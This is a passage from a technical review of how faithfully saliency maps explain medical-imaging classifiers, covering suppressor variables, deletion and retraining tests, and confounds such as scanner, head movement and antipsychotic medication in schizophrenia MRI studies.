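|---|---|
| both | 100% |
| only $x_2$, with $x_1$ blacked out | 0% |
| only $x_1$, with $x_2$ blacked out | 20% |

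The model trained on both inputs depends as strongly on $x_2$ as on $x_1$, even though the second row looks like proof that all the information lies in $x_1$. A collapse in accuracy after a region is blacked out therefore doesn't show that the original network ignored everything outside that region.

The correction applied to the UK Biobank targets may even have led the network to use suppressors. A person's caudate volume is the target plus the part that other brain measurements can predict, just as $x_1$ is *z* plus *d*. If the other measurements explain half of the differences in caudate volume, the volume alone can explain only half of the target. The network explained 88% of it, so it would have had to use other information too, perhaps the size of other structures.

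Grad-CAM's failure to mark the putamen is still an error, because a faithful map has to mark a region that the network can't do without. Some of LRP's false positives may have been faithful, if they marked suppressors that the network used. But SmoothGrad and input times gradient should also mark suppressors, and both did well in those tests. The network's use of other regions was therefore probably spread thinly over many voxels, and suppressors are unlikely to explain most of LRP's distant peaks.

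The third row of the table suggests that researchers running such experiments could also train a network on the target region alone. If it did as well as the network trained on the whole scan, the rest of the brain would add little, even as a suppressor. If it did much worse, they should expect some saliency outside the region.

### PatternLocal

Haufe's formula needs one set of input weights that applies to every image, which a deep network doesn't have. Gjølbye and colleagues developed PatternLocal, which applies the same idea to one image at a time. It starts with a simple linear model that imitates the network near that image. They mostly used LIME to get this model. LIME hides random patches of the image and records how the network's output changes. PatternLocal then calculates the covariance between each patch and the linear model's output across real training images, giving more weight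 to images that resemble the one being explained.

They show how this works with three inputs and a score that depends on two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d, \qquad S = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$$

For $s_1 = 2$, $s_2 = 1$ and *d* = 1, the gradient is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor $x_3$ seems as important as $x_1$. If both signals have variance 1, the inputs' covariances with the local linear model's output are (1, 2, 0), so the suppressor is assigned no importance.

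This calculation uses the covariances of the whole population, but PatternLocal gives nearby images more weight, which changes the covariances. In the earlier example with $x_1 = z + d$ and $x_2 = d$, if the weights follow a bell curve centred on the person with a standard deviation of 1, the corrected values are proportional to (1, −0.8), and most of the suppressor's importance returns. With a standard deviation of 10, they are proportional to (1, −0.04), but a neighbourhood that wide includes almost everyone. PatternLocal therefore becomes less able to remove suppressors as it focuses more narrowly on one person.

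PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on several of the *XAI-TRIS* tasks, but its results on the brain lesions were mixed. Its mass accuracy for the whole map was 3%, about the same as LIME's and lower than both edge filters'. Counting only values above 0.9 raised it to 17%, which was higher than LIME's 2% but lower than the 46% for integrated gradients.

Gjølbye and colleagues also measured how far, on average, a map's intensity would have to move to match the lesions. For the whole map, the distance was 17% of the image's diagonal for PatternLocal and 10% for integrated gradients. For the strongest values alone, it was 10% for PatternLocal and 17% for integrated gradients. So PatternLocal's peaks tended to be near the lesions but often not inside them, partly because its patches don't follow the lesions' outlines. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal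 consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

### Visible structures get high scores anyway

Suppressors are not the only uninformative features that maps mark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether a map's values depend mainly on what the network has learned or on how much a feature stands out in the image. They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark, and trained networks in three settings:

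- 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the answer.
- Half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it was uninformative.
- No training image had it.

The networks in the first setting learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The networks in the second setting had an AUC of about 0.89 on every set of test images.

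Clark and colleagues then made two copies of each test image, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods: deconvolution, integrated gradients, gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP. They divided the average saliency in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, however the network had been trained.

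Across all three settings, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the highest values.

A second experiment changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Every method except deconvolution assigned more importance to lightness when the images were brighter, regardless of how the model had been trained. Clark and colleagues conclude that saliency depends mostly on how prominent a feature is in the image.

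The results are a serious problem for anyone who uses these maps to detect shortcuts in a network, since a watermark that the network relies on looks almost the same as one it has learned to disregard. But the experiment is less decisive about faithfulness, because Clark and colleagues dropped the signs of the maps before calculating the ratio. Suppose two parts of the watermark contribute 5 and −5 to one network's score, and 5 and 5 to another's. The watermark has no overall effect on the first score and raises the second by 10, but without the signs, both maps total 10. Adding up the signed values would show whether the methods can distinguish these networks.

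A watermark may also affect a network trained on images without watermarks. The AUC of such networks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had watermarks, so the watermark must have changed the scores of some images, and a faithful saliency map of those images should mark it.

Some saliency methods also depend on how brightness is coded, which is harder to defend. Clark and colleagues reversed the code, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright, and trained new networks. The pictures and the networks' accuracy were essentially unchanged, but with gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the saliency of its area instead of raising it. This is probably because these methods measure contributions relative to zero, which means black in one code and white in the other. Brain scans have the same problem, since the meaning of zero depends on how the researchers rescaled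 them.

Clark and colleagues warn that artificial lesions may make attribution methods look better than they are, because a method that highlights anything conspicuous will highlight a conspicuous lesion. Researchers could control for this by adding decoys, such as spots that are just as bright as the lesions but equally common in both classes. Clark and colleagues used photographs, however, and did not test Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or the plain gradient.

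A test closer to schizophrenia would thin the cortex by about 3% in many regions of half the healthy scans. It would also add decoys, which are equally visible changes to other regions in scans chosen at random. If a saliency map marked both kinds of change equally, either the method would be responding to their visibility or the network would be using the decoys as suppressors, which help it classify scans without carrying information about the thinning. Researchers could distinguish the two by removing the decoys and checking whether the network's score changes.

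## Removing the highlighted voxels

A deletion test removes the parts of a scan that a saliency map marks as important and measures how far the network's output falls. If the network depends on those parts, the output should fall quickly. Researchers can run the test on any trained classifier without knowing which parts of the brain schizophrenia affects. However, the result depends on what replaces the removed voxels, and the test can fail when several regions carry the same information.

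### The area under the confidence curve

The usual form of the test comes from *RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers. The researcher divides an image into patches, ranks them by saliency and records the network's confidence in its answer. They then remove the top few per cent of the patches, record the confidence again, and continue until nothing is left. The area under the resulting curve summarises the test:

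$$\text{AUCC} = \int_0^1 p(q)\,dq$$

Here *p*(*q*) is the confidence after removing a share *q* of the image. A smaller area is better. (The AUCC has nothing to do with the AUC that measures a classifier's accuracy.)

Suppose a scan has four patches and the network starts with a confidence of 0.90. Removing the patches in one map's order lowers the confidence to 0.50, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.30, and the area under this curve is 0.44. With another map's order, the confidence falls to 0.88, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.30, and the area is 0.76. Both curves end at 0.30 because both end with an empty image.

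An area of 0.44 is hard to interpret by itself. Some networks' confidence drops whenever any part of the scan is missing, so every map for such a network will produce a small area. Researchers therefore also remove patches in random order and compare the two areas.

The insertion test instead starts from an empty image and adds patches, the most salient first, so a larger area under the curve is better. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion favours maps that sharply pick out a few decisive places, while insertion favours more spread-out maps because they add secondary evidence early. The paper prefers deletion because the first steps stay close to the real image.

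### Four ways to remove a patch of a breast scan

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran both tests on a breast MRI classifier. They had 1,022 scans of single breasts, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. Their classifier is a transformer, which combines patches of the scan using attention weights. They compared seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM and several that use the attention weights.

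Patches were removed in four ways. The first two filled the patch with a single value, −10 for "black" or 10 for "white". The scans' brightness had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and both fill values lie outside the range of the test scans. The third method filled the patch with the darkest value in the same scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the patch out of the transformer's attention calculations, so it needed no replacement value.

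The table shows the deletion areas for random order and four of the methods. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM both weight attention by gradients, but only Gradient Attention Rollout follows attention through all the layers. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies each cell by its own gradient rather than by an average gradient.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
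|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beat random order by only 0.008, and the two 95% confidence intervals overlapped. HiResCAM did slightly worse than random order. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beat random order by 0.176, although the network and the maps were the same.

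Abnormal values can hide such a difference, as a model with two inputs shows. Suppose its score is *S* = 3*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ and its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−*S*)). When both inputs are 1, the confidence is 0.97.

| Value put in place of the input | Confidence without *x*₁ | Confidence without *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| −10 (far outside the normal range) | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Replacing the important input with the average value lowers the confidence far more than replacing the unimportant one. Replacing either input with −10 destroys the confidence, because such an extreme value has a large effect even when the input's weight is small.

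Something similar probably happened with the breast scans. If a network gives the same three probabilities to every ruined image, its confidence in the correct class, averaged over the three classes, is exactly one third. The area for random black patches was 0.355, so close to one third that the first few patches must have ruined most scans. The maps could therefore do little better than random patches.

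In Poolpol and colleagues' deletion table, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout led under all four ways of removing patches, and the differences between these two were smaller than the uncertainty. The order of the other methods hardly changed either. The four ways of removing patches differed mostly in how clearly they separated the methods from random order. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on how one removes the patches.

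Grad-CAM maps remove one large connected area, while random order makes scattered holes, and this difference could contribute to Grad-CAM's lead. The researchers tried averaging the Grad-CAM maps for the three classes, ignoring the signs of the gradients. The averaged maps are just as coarse, but their deletion area was 0.475, much closer to the 0.512 for random order. So most of the lead came from distinguishing evidence for the network's answer from evidence for the other answers. A schizophrenia researcher who drops the signs of a map would lose this distinction.

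The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans and found 53% of the malignant cases. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a saliency map should be faithful however well the network performs. This is correct, since a poor network's predictions also depend on something in the scan. But they acknowledge that stronger networks might give a different ranking.

Grad-CAM's success here doesn't contradict its failure to find the putamen in the UK Biobank tests, because doing better than random patches is much easier than marking the right structure. This kind of transformer also keeps the same grid of patches in every layer, so Grad-CAM loses less resolution than it does in a convolutional network.

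The convolutional networks that Jelitzki and colleagues used for schizophrenia can't use attention masking, because the networks' filters need a number for every voxel. A deletion test on those networks would have to replace the removed voxels with normal-looking values, such as the average of many healthy scans.

### Brain tumours and chest X-rays

In *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues (2026) tested saliency maps of a 3D convolutional network that distinguishes two brain tumours, glioma and meningioma. The network classified 96% of 450 held-out patients correctly. They applied Grad-CAM to the first three of its four stages. The last stage has only 4 × 4 × 4 cells, so they trained a decoder, a second network that reconstructs the scan from the classifier's feature maps, and computed a map from the decoder.

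The second column of the table gives the fall in confidence after replacing the top 10% of voxels with average values, minus the fall after replacing random voxels. The last column shows how often the map's highest-valued voxel lay inside the tumour. The table omits the third stage, which had the worst deletion and insertion areas.

| Map | Extra fall in confidence | Deletion area | Insertion area | Peak in tumour |
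|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 0.233 | 0.584 | 0.919 | 22% |
| Second stage | 0.291 | 0.616 | 0.851 | 6% |
| Decoder | 0.217 | 0.506 | 0.887 | 80% |

Each of the three maps scores best on at least one measure, so a researcher who reported only one measure could recommend any of them. The second stage has the largest extra fall in confidence, although its peak is almost never in the tumour.

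The decoder's map also shows that a good deletion score doesn't prove that a method has captured how the network reached its answer, so a deletion test can't replace a randomisation test. Pagonis and colleagues computed this map from the average brightness of the reconstruction, without using the diagnosis score. Such a map can still score well because a tumour stands out in a scan. A map that marks conspicuous things will often mark the tumour, which the network needs to make its diagnosis.

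One can also measure the effect of each patch directly. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) divided chest X-rays into 16 × 16 patches, covered one at a time with grey, and recorded how the model's preference for its answer changed. They mostly studied vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. For one of these, MedGemma-4B, the attention maps had a rank correlation of −0.10 with the measured effects, so the patches they highlighted mattered slightly less than the others.

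Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14. But it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had hardly any effect for its maps to match. Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested an ordinary classifier trained on chest X-rays as a control. Its insertion area was 0.690, compared with 0.666 for random order. This difference was statistically clear but small, which may again be partly due to the filling.

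Covering patches one at a time is computationally practical for brain scans. A scan with 64 voxels per side contains 512 patches of 8 × 8 × 8 voxels, so making the whole map takes 512 runs of the network and doesn't require an attribution method.

### Training a new network after the removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the drop in accuracy in a deletion test comes from unfamiliar-looking images. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on photographs with the same share of pixels replaced reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information, and the original network had failed because it had never seen such images.

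They therefore proposed a test called remove and retrain. The researcher computes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with an average value, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. If the maps found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall sharply. With the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy fell less than when random pixels were removed. Averaging each method's maps over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, still didn't make them better than random. Two variants that took the mean square or the variance of the noisy maps did far better than random.

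Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images, but the new network may work differently from the one the map describes. If the original network used only one of two redundant regions, the new network can learn to use the other, and a faithful map then gets the worst possible score. Retraining measures whether the remaining voxels contain information about the diagnosis, so it is better suited to checking the location of a target, as in the UK Biobank experiments, than to finding out what an existing network uses.

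An artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues made to support retraining shows the difference clearly. Each example has 16 features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}{10}$$

The label depends on whether *z* is positive. Only the first four features are informative, because the vector **a** is zero for the rest. All 16 contain the shared noise η, in amounts given by **d**, and **ε** is independent noise. The researchers fitted a linear model and then removed features, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but when they retrained the model, it didn't fall until they started to remove the informative features.

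Hooker and colleagues treat the first result as a mistake by the deletion test. But the weights of the best linear model are proportional to

$$\mathbf{w} \propto \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{d}\,\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{|\mathbf{d}|^2 + 0.01}$$

The second term gives the 12 uninformative features non-zero weights, so the first model depended on them as suppressor variables. The retrained model could cancel the noise using only the four informative features. Both tests were therefore correct, but one measured what the first model used and the other measured where the information was.

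Retraining can also produce misleading scores because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed region. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a network that reports whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A correct map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. The new network can use the position of the hole to get the answer, so accuracy stays high and the correct map gets a bad score.

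The same could happen with schizophrenia scans. If Jelitzki and colleagues used the ordinary Grad-CAM formula for patients and the reversed one for controls, the holes would tend to be in different places in the two groups. A new network could then diagnose people from the holes even if their brains were identical. Rong and colleagues reduce this problem by filling the holes with noisy estimates that make their outlines hard to detect. They found that retraining then hardly changed the results, so skipping it could save up to 99% of the computation.

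Blurry maps have an unfair advantage too. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90% of the pixels from photographs of birds. A retrained network still classified 62% of the photographs correctly when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 5% when they formed a single random rectangle, although neither choice used information about a network. Slightly blurring saliency maps improved their average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add information about the network. Grad-CAM's maps are blurry to begin with, so here too they need a baseline of random patches of the same size.

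### Keeping only 5% of a brain recording

In *Interpreting models interpreting brain dynamics*, Rahman, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) kept the highlighted data and removed everything else, a procedure they call "Retain and Retrain". They applied it to functional MRI of 160 people with schizophrenia and 151 controls. They also studied 314 people with autism and 255 controls, and 186 people with Alzheimer's disease and 186 controls.

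They condensed each recording into 53 time courses, each showing the activity of one set of brain areas while the person rested in the scanner. Their network processes these in chronological order. For some experiments, they first trained it on recordings of healthy people and then on the diagnoses. They computed saliency maps with integrated gradients and a version averaged over noisy copies, kept the 5% of values with the highest saliency, and set the rest to zero. They then calculated the correlations between all 1,378 pairs of the resulting time courses and trained a support vector machine (a simpler kind of classifier) to recognise patients from these correlations.

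The baseline was a random 5% of the values. For all three disorders, the new classifier's AUC was significantly higher with the salient values than with the random ones, even when the original network had been trained on data from very few people. The article gives the AUCs only in charts. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the network had found parts of the recordings relevant to each disorder.

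The salient values did help another classifier, so the maps were probably not meaningless. But the random baseline was weaker than it looks. In a recording with 200 time points, two time courses that each keep a random 5% of their values share only 0.5 time points on average (200 × 0.05 × 0.05), and a correlation calculated from so little overlap is almost worthless. If the salient values of both time courses fall at the same moments, the two can share ten time points.

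Rahman and colleagues found this kind of bunching. In people with schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease, the salient values were concentrated in short periods, while in controls they were spread more evenly over time. The researchers also explain that the random baseline improves with more data because the correlations become easier to estimate. A fairer baseline would keep the bunching, for example by shifting each person's mask in time.

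The bunching creates a second problem. The zeros make the positions of the kept values visible, and those positions may reveal the diagnosis by themselves, like the holes in the photographs. The saliency maps explained the network's predictions, which would mostly match the known diagnoses for the people it trained on. The new classifier could therefore have learned to recognise those predictions from the timing. One could check this by replacing the kept values with random numbers, without changing their positions, and seeing whether the classifier still works.

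But timing can't be the whole explanation, because in autism the salient values still beat the random ones even though the bunching didn't differ between patients and controls. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the highlighted pixels and retraining. All the attribution methods scored within a narrow range, so even a well-controlled success would be little help in identifying the best one.

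### Replacing regions with healthy averages

In *Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a deletion test on schizophrenia classifiers without retraining them. The 137 patients and 190 controls each had a functional scan and a diffusion scan, which traces white-matter connections. The researchers divided the brain into 116 regions and gave the network several measurements of each region, plus the strength of the connections between regions. The network classified 70% of people correctly from the functional data and 73% from the diffusion data.

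They ranked the regions by the gradient of the disease score with respect to each region's measurements. Then, for patients in the test set, they replaced the top-ranked regions with the average of healthy controls and tracked the predicted probability of schizophrenia as they replaced more. For comparison, they also replaced regions in five random orders. The probability fell faster when they started with the top-ranked regions.

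Of this section's schizophrenia experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a saliency map marks what a classifier uses. Zhang and colleagues tested the original network and used replacement values within the normal range. Compared with five random orders, the saliency order would come first by chance one time in six, but they report the same result for all seven of their datasets, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In one of the seven, which consists of structural scans of people with mild cognitive impairment, they removed voxels instead of regions.

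However, this result shows only that the gradient's ranking was better than a random one, and it could still contain many errors. The map also covers only each region's own measurements, so it could miss a region that matters through its connections. The schizophrenia networks did not take structural scans as input, so the experiment is not evidence that Grad-CAM maps of the right frontal lobe are accurate.

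Zhang and colleagues also report that the most important regions, which include the hippocampus, the amygdala and prefrontal areas, are consistent with earlier research. The deletion test can't show whether the illness affects those regions.

### When one region can stand in for another

Deletion tests can miss inputs that a network uses if those inputs are redundant. Suppose a network's output is max(*x*₁, *x*₂), both inputs are 1, and removing an input sets it to 0. Removing either *x*₁ or *x*₂ alone leaves the output at 1, and so does removing a third input, *x*₃, that has no effect on the output.

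| Order of removal | Output before and after each removal | Area |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| *x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 |
| *x*₃, *x*₁, *x*₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 |

Deleting *x*₁ or *x*₂ alone does not change the output, because the other keeps it at 1. Covering the inputs one at a time would therefore give all three an importance of zero. A map that ranks *x*₁ first but misses *x*₂ gets the same score as a map that ranks the irrelevant input first.

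An insertion test can tell those two maps apart, because adding *x*₁ to an empty input raises the output from 0 to 1, while adding *x*₃ does nothing. But insertion has trouble with the opposite case, min(*x*₁, *x*₂). Adding either input alone leaves the output at 0, whereas deleting either one from the full input lowers it from 1 to 0, so it's worth running both insertion and deletion tests.

The two sides of the brain are a source of redundancy. If a network responds to a thin frontal cortex on either side, blacking out the right frontal lobe may leave its score unchanged, even though the network uses that lobe. Removing each region together with its mirror image is one way to check for this.

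When a disorder's effects are spread thinly over the brain, removing a few regions can barely change the network's confidence, even if the score doesn't depend on a maximum. Suppose 60 regions each add 0.05 to a patient's score, for a total of 3, and confidence follows the same formula as in the two-input model above. Removing any three regions lowers the score to 2.85 and the confidence from 0.953 to 0.945. If three regions had contributed 1 each and the others nothing, removing those three would have lowered the confidence to 0.5.

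When the evidence is spread thinly across the brain, every order of removal produces the same curve, so a perfect saliency map scores the same as a random one. Schizophrenia may be close to this case because cortical thinning is so widespread. In functional MRI, *A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for fMRI time-series classification* reports that a schizophrenia classifier's gradients differed significantly between patients and controls in a variety of regions. A schizophrenia map that fails to beat random order could therefore be either wrong or an accurate map of a network that uses many regions about equally.

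Removing regions in random orders can help distinguish these possibilities. If a network relies on a few regions, its confidence in a given patient will drop suddenly when one of them is removed, and the drop will come early in some random orders and late in others. If the evidence is spread evenly, all the random curves for that patient will look alike. Researchers could check this before computing any saliency maps, and if the curves did look alike, they would know that ranking the regions is of little use for understanding that network.

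## Scanner, medication, movement and other things a schizophrenia classifier can use

Even a perfectly faithful saliency map shows only where in a scan a network finds its information. That information may come from a confound, something other than the illness that differs between patients and controls and affects the scan. For example, most people with schizophrenia take antipsychotic drugs, and healthy controls don't. Training rewards a network for classifying scans correctly, whether it does so by detecting the effects of the illness or of the drugs.

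### An AUC of 0.96 that fell to 0.71

*Identifying Schizophrenia Using Structural MRI With a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Oh et al., 2020) pooled 873 structural scans from five public datasets and discarded seven because of movement, noise or errors. Its 3D convolutional network had an AUC of 0.96 on held-out scans from the same datasets. When the network was trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth, the AUC was between 0.71 and 0.90. On 60 scans from a hospital in South Korea, it was 0.72.

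Oh and colleagues suggest that the Korean scans were harder to classify because the patients were younger and had been ill for less time, 4.9 years on average compared with 10.7 in one of the public datasets. This may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain the 0.71 on the BrainGluSchi dataset, whose participants were 36.7 years old on average, older than those in three of the other four datasets. The Korean result is also imprecise. With 30 patients and 30 controls, the 95% confidence interval around 0.72 runs from roughly 0.59 to 0.85.

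Recognising which dataset a scan came from would hardly have helped the network, because patients made up between 49% and 54% of the scans in every dataset. A network that identified the dataset perfectly and always guessed its more common diagnosis would have been right 52% of the time. The article lists 204 scans but only 190 people for one dataset, so a few people may have been in both the training and test sets, but this can't explain much of the network's accuracy either.

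That leaves cues that separated patients from controls within each dataset but worked less well elsewhere. The article doesn't describe removing the skull or aligning the heads to a template, so the network could have used the scalp, the neck and the position of the head. For instance, antipsychotics often cause weight gain, which could thicken the fat under the scalp.

Oh and colleagues equalised the average brightness of the two groups within each dataset, then tried to predict the diagnosis from each scan's average brightness and got 51% right. They conclude that image quality and intensity did not affect the classification. Their check doesn't rule out an effect of image quality, because a sharp scan and a blurred one can have the same average brightness.

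They also blacked out one of eight wedge-shaped regions in every scan and retrained the network. The AUC fell to just under 0.6 without the wedge containing the right temporal lobe, but was still 0.89 without the right frontal wedge. The first result is odd if the network was detecting ordinary anatomical differences, because cortical thinning in schizophrenia is so widespread that a retrained network should have found useful information in the other seven wedges. The network may have relied on something peculiar to that part of the image, or that training run may have failed. Training several copies without the wedge would show which explanation is right.

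### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar scans

*Magnetic resonance imaging–based machine learning classification of schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Di Camillo, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 119 studies with 12,723 patients and 13,196 controls. The table gives its estimates of how many people in each group the classifiers identified correctly.

| Studies | Patients identified | Controls identified |
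|---|---|---|
| Structural MRI | 77.1% | 77.5% |
| All types of MRI, tested within the same data | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| All types of MRI, tested on independent data | 69.2% | 74.2% |

If the classifiers' scores are normally distributed, the structural MRI figures correspond to an AUC of about 0.85 and the independent-data figures to about 0.79. The seven networks of Jelitzki and colleagues, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85, are therefore fairly typical. The pooled figures are probably somewhat high, because Di Camillo and colleagues used the best-performing model when a study reported several.

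Some individual results are far higher. *Detecting schizophrenia with 3D structural brain MRI using deep learning* reports an AUC of 0.987 on three open datasets. *Machine learning-based morphological brain analysis in schizophrenia and unaffected siblings* (2026) says AUCs now often exceed 0.85 to 0.90 and mentions accuracies of up to 98.9%.

Studies with larger samples have not consistently produced such figures. *Mapping Neurochemical Signatures Onto Brain Structure for Neurotransmitter-Informed Discrimination of Schizophrenia Patients* (Hahn, Raabe and colleagues, 2025) used scans of 445 patients and 414 matched controls. A model based on 50 components of grey matter volume correctly identified 58.4% of the patients and 81.9% of the controls, an average of 70%.

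A fall in accuracy on independent data is a warning sign, but it doesn't identify the cause, so each possible confound needs its own evidence. The new patients may have milder symptoms, the new scanner may produce different contrast, or the original network may have memorised its training scans.

### Scanner and site

Scanners differ in magnetic field strength, manufacturer and settings, all of which affect image brightness and sharpness. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists MRI scanner manufacturer among the shortcuts that diagnostic networks have used.

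How much a network can gain by recognising the scanner depends on how unevenly patients and controls are split between scanners. If 70% of patients and 30% of controls used scanner A, and everyone else used scanner B, a network that recognised the scanner would classify 70% of people correctly without detecting anything about the brain. If both scanners had the same share of patients, recognising the scanner would not help. The numbers of patients and controls on each scanner are therefore worth publishing next to any saliency map.

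### Head movement

Movement during a scan blurs the boundary between grey and white matter, which can make the cortex look thinner than it is. If patients move more than controls, a network could use the blur to recognise them. Oh and colleagues excluded only two scans for excessive movement, so milder blur probably remained in their data.

Software can detect poor scans even from scanners that were not in its training data. *Automated quality control of T1-weighted brain MRI scans for clinical research datasets* reports a balanced accuracy (the average of the percentages of good and bad scans classified correctly) of 78% at sites left out of training. This shows that a T1-weighted scan contains information about its quality, but not that people with schizophrenia move more or that any diagnostic network uses this information.

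Suppose movement blurs 30% of patients' scans but only 15% of controls' scans, and the two groups are the same size. A network that detected blur perfectly, and called everyone with a blurred scan a patient, would classify 57.5% of people correctly. If it correctly identified only 78% of blurred scans and 78% of sharp ones, that would fall to 54%. A difference in movement this large couldn't produce an accuracy of 77% by itself, but it could contribute as much as some of the real anatomical differences do.

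### Antipsychotic medication

Medication is harder to rule out because it almost coincides with the diagnosis. In the public data for which Oh and colleagues report medication use, 93% of patients took antipsychotics, and in the Korean data all patients did. If 93% of patients and no controls took antipsychotics, a network that detected antipsychotic use perfectly and nothing else would have an AUC of 0.97 for diagnosis.

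The ENIGMA study of cortical anatomy found that cortical differences from controls were two to three times as large in medicated patients as in unmedicated patients. Patients on higher doses also tended to have a thinner cortex. Doctors may prescribe more medication to people who are more severely ill, so these associations can't show how much of the thinning the drugs cause. Whatever the cause, a network trained mostly on medicated patients has a larger difference to detect, in the same regions.

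Di Camillo and colleagues provide some evidence that classifiers don't mainly detect the effects of long-term medication. In studies of first-episode psychosis, classifiers correctly identified 78.3% of patients and 78.2% of controls. In studies of chronic patients, the figures were 79.1% and 85.0%. A classifier that mainly detected accumulated drug effects should have identified far fewer of the first-episode patients. But many people already take antipsychotics by their first research scan, so classifiers could still be detecting drug effects that appear quickly.

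The meta-analysis also found no significant relationship between medication dose and accuracy. It used the dose at the time of the scan, which Di Camillo and colleagues warn may be a poor measure of the total amount a person has taken.

### Age, sex and smoking

In the MCIC scans that Jelitzki and colleagues used, patients were on average two years older than controls. The standard deviation of age in that collection is about 12 years, so a network that could determine age perfectly would classify only 53% of people correctly using age alone. Using sex alone, it would classify 56% correctly. Neither difference comes close to explaining the networks' performance.

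Networks can detect such characteristics even when people can't see the features that reveal them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* describes earlier work by the same group in which Alzheimer's classifiers used invisible cues to sex and race. Age can also affect the regions that interest schizophrenia researchers. Zhang and colleagues found that temporal lobe brightness increased with age among healthy people in ADNI, the Alzheimer's study.

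Brain ageing can still affect a classifier's output when participants are matched by age. Hahn and colleagues found that accelerated brain ageing, meaning how much older a brain looks than its owner is, explained 11% of the variation in their model's scores. This is an effect of the illness if schizophrenia makes the brain look older, but a confound if smoking or medication does. Di Camillo and colleagues mention both possibilities when they discuss why classifiers recognised controls more reliably in older samples, but they did not measure the effect of smoking on the brain.

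### Why a faithful map can't separate illness from medication

A saliency map depends on two things:

$$M = F(\theta, x)$$

Here *x* is the scan, θ is the network's trained weights, and *F* is the attribution method. Training determines θ from the scans and diagnoses, without any information about why the scans differ.

If every patient takes antipsychotics, saliency maps can't show whether a classifier is using an effect of schizophrenia or an effect of the drugs. Schizophrenia might thin the temporal cortex by 0.1 mm while the drugs have no effect on it, or the drugs might cause all of that thinning. The scans and diagnoses would be identical in either case, so training with the same random seed would produce the same network and saliency maps. A better attribution method wouldn't help, because it would receive the same network and scans.

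Scores for unmedicated patients could show whether the illness or the drugs thin the cortex. If the illness does, the network should give these patients about the same scores as medicated patients, and if the drugs do, they should score like controls. This comparison needs only the network's scores and the patients' medication records.

### One diagnosis, different patients

Psychiatrists base the diagnosis on interviews, so the labels contain errors and judgement calls. Datasets also define the patient group differently. Oh and colleagues combined 240 scans from people with a strict diagnosis of schizophrenia with 181 from people diagnosed under a broader definition that includes schizoaffective disorder, in which people also have episodes of depression or mania.

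Errors in the labels limit how accurate a classifier that detects schizophrenia itself can appear. Suppose interviews give 5% of participants in each group the wrong diagnosis. A network that detected the illness perfectly would agree with only 95% of the labels. A network that detected antipsychotic use could score higher, because people wrongly diagnosed with schizophrenia usually receive the drugs too. An accuracy of nearly 99% is therefore a reason to look for confounds.

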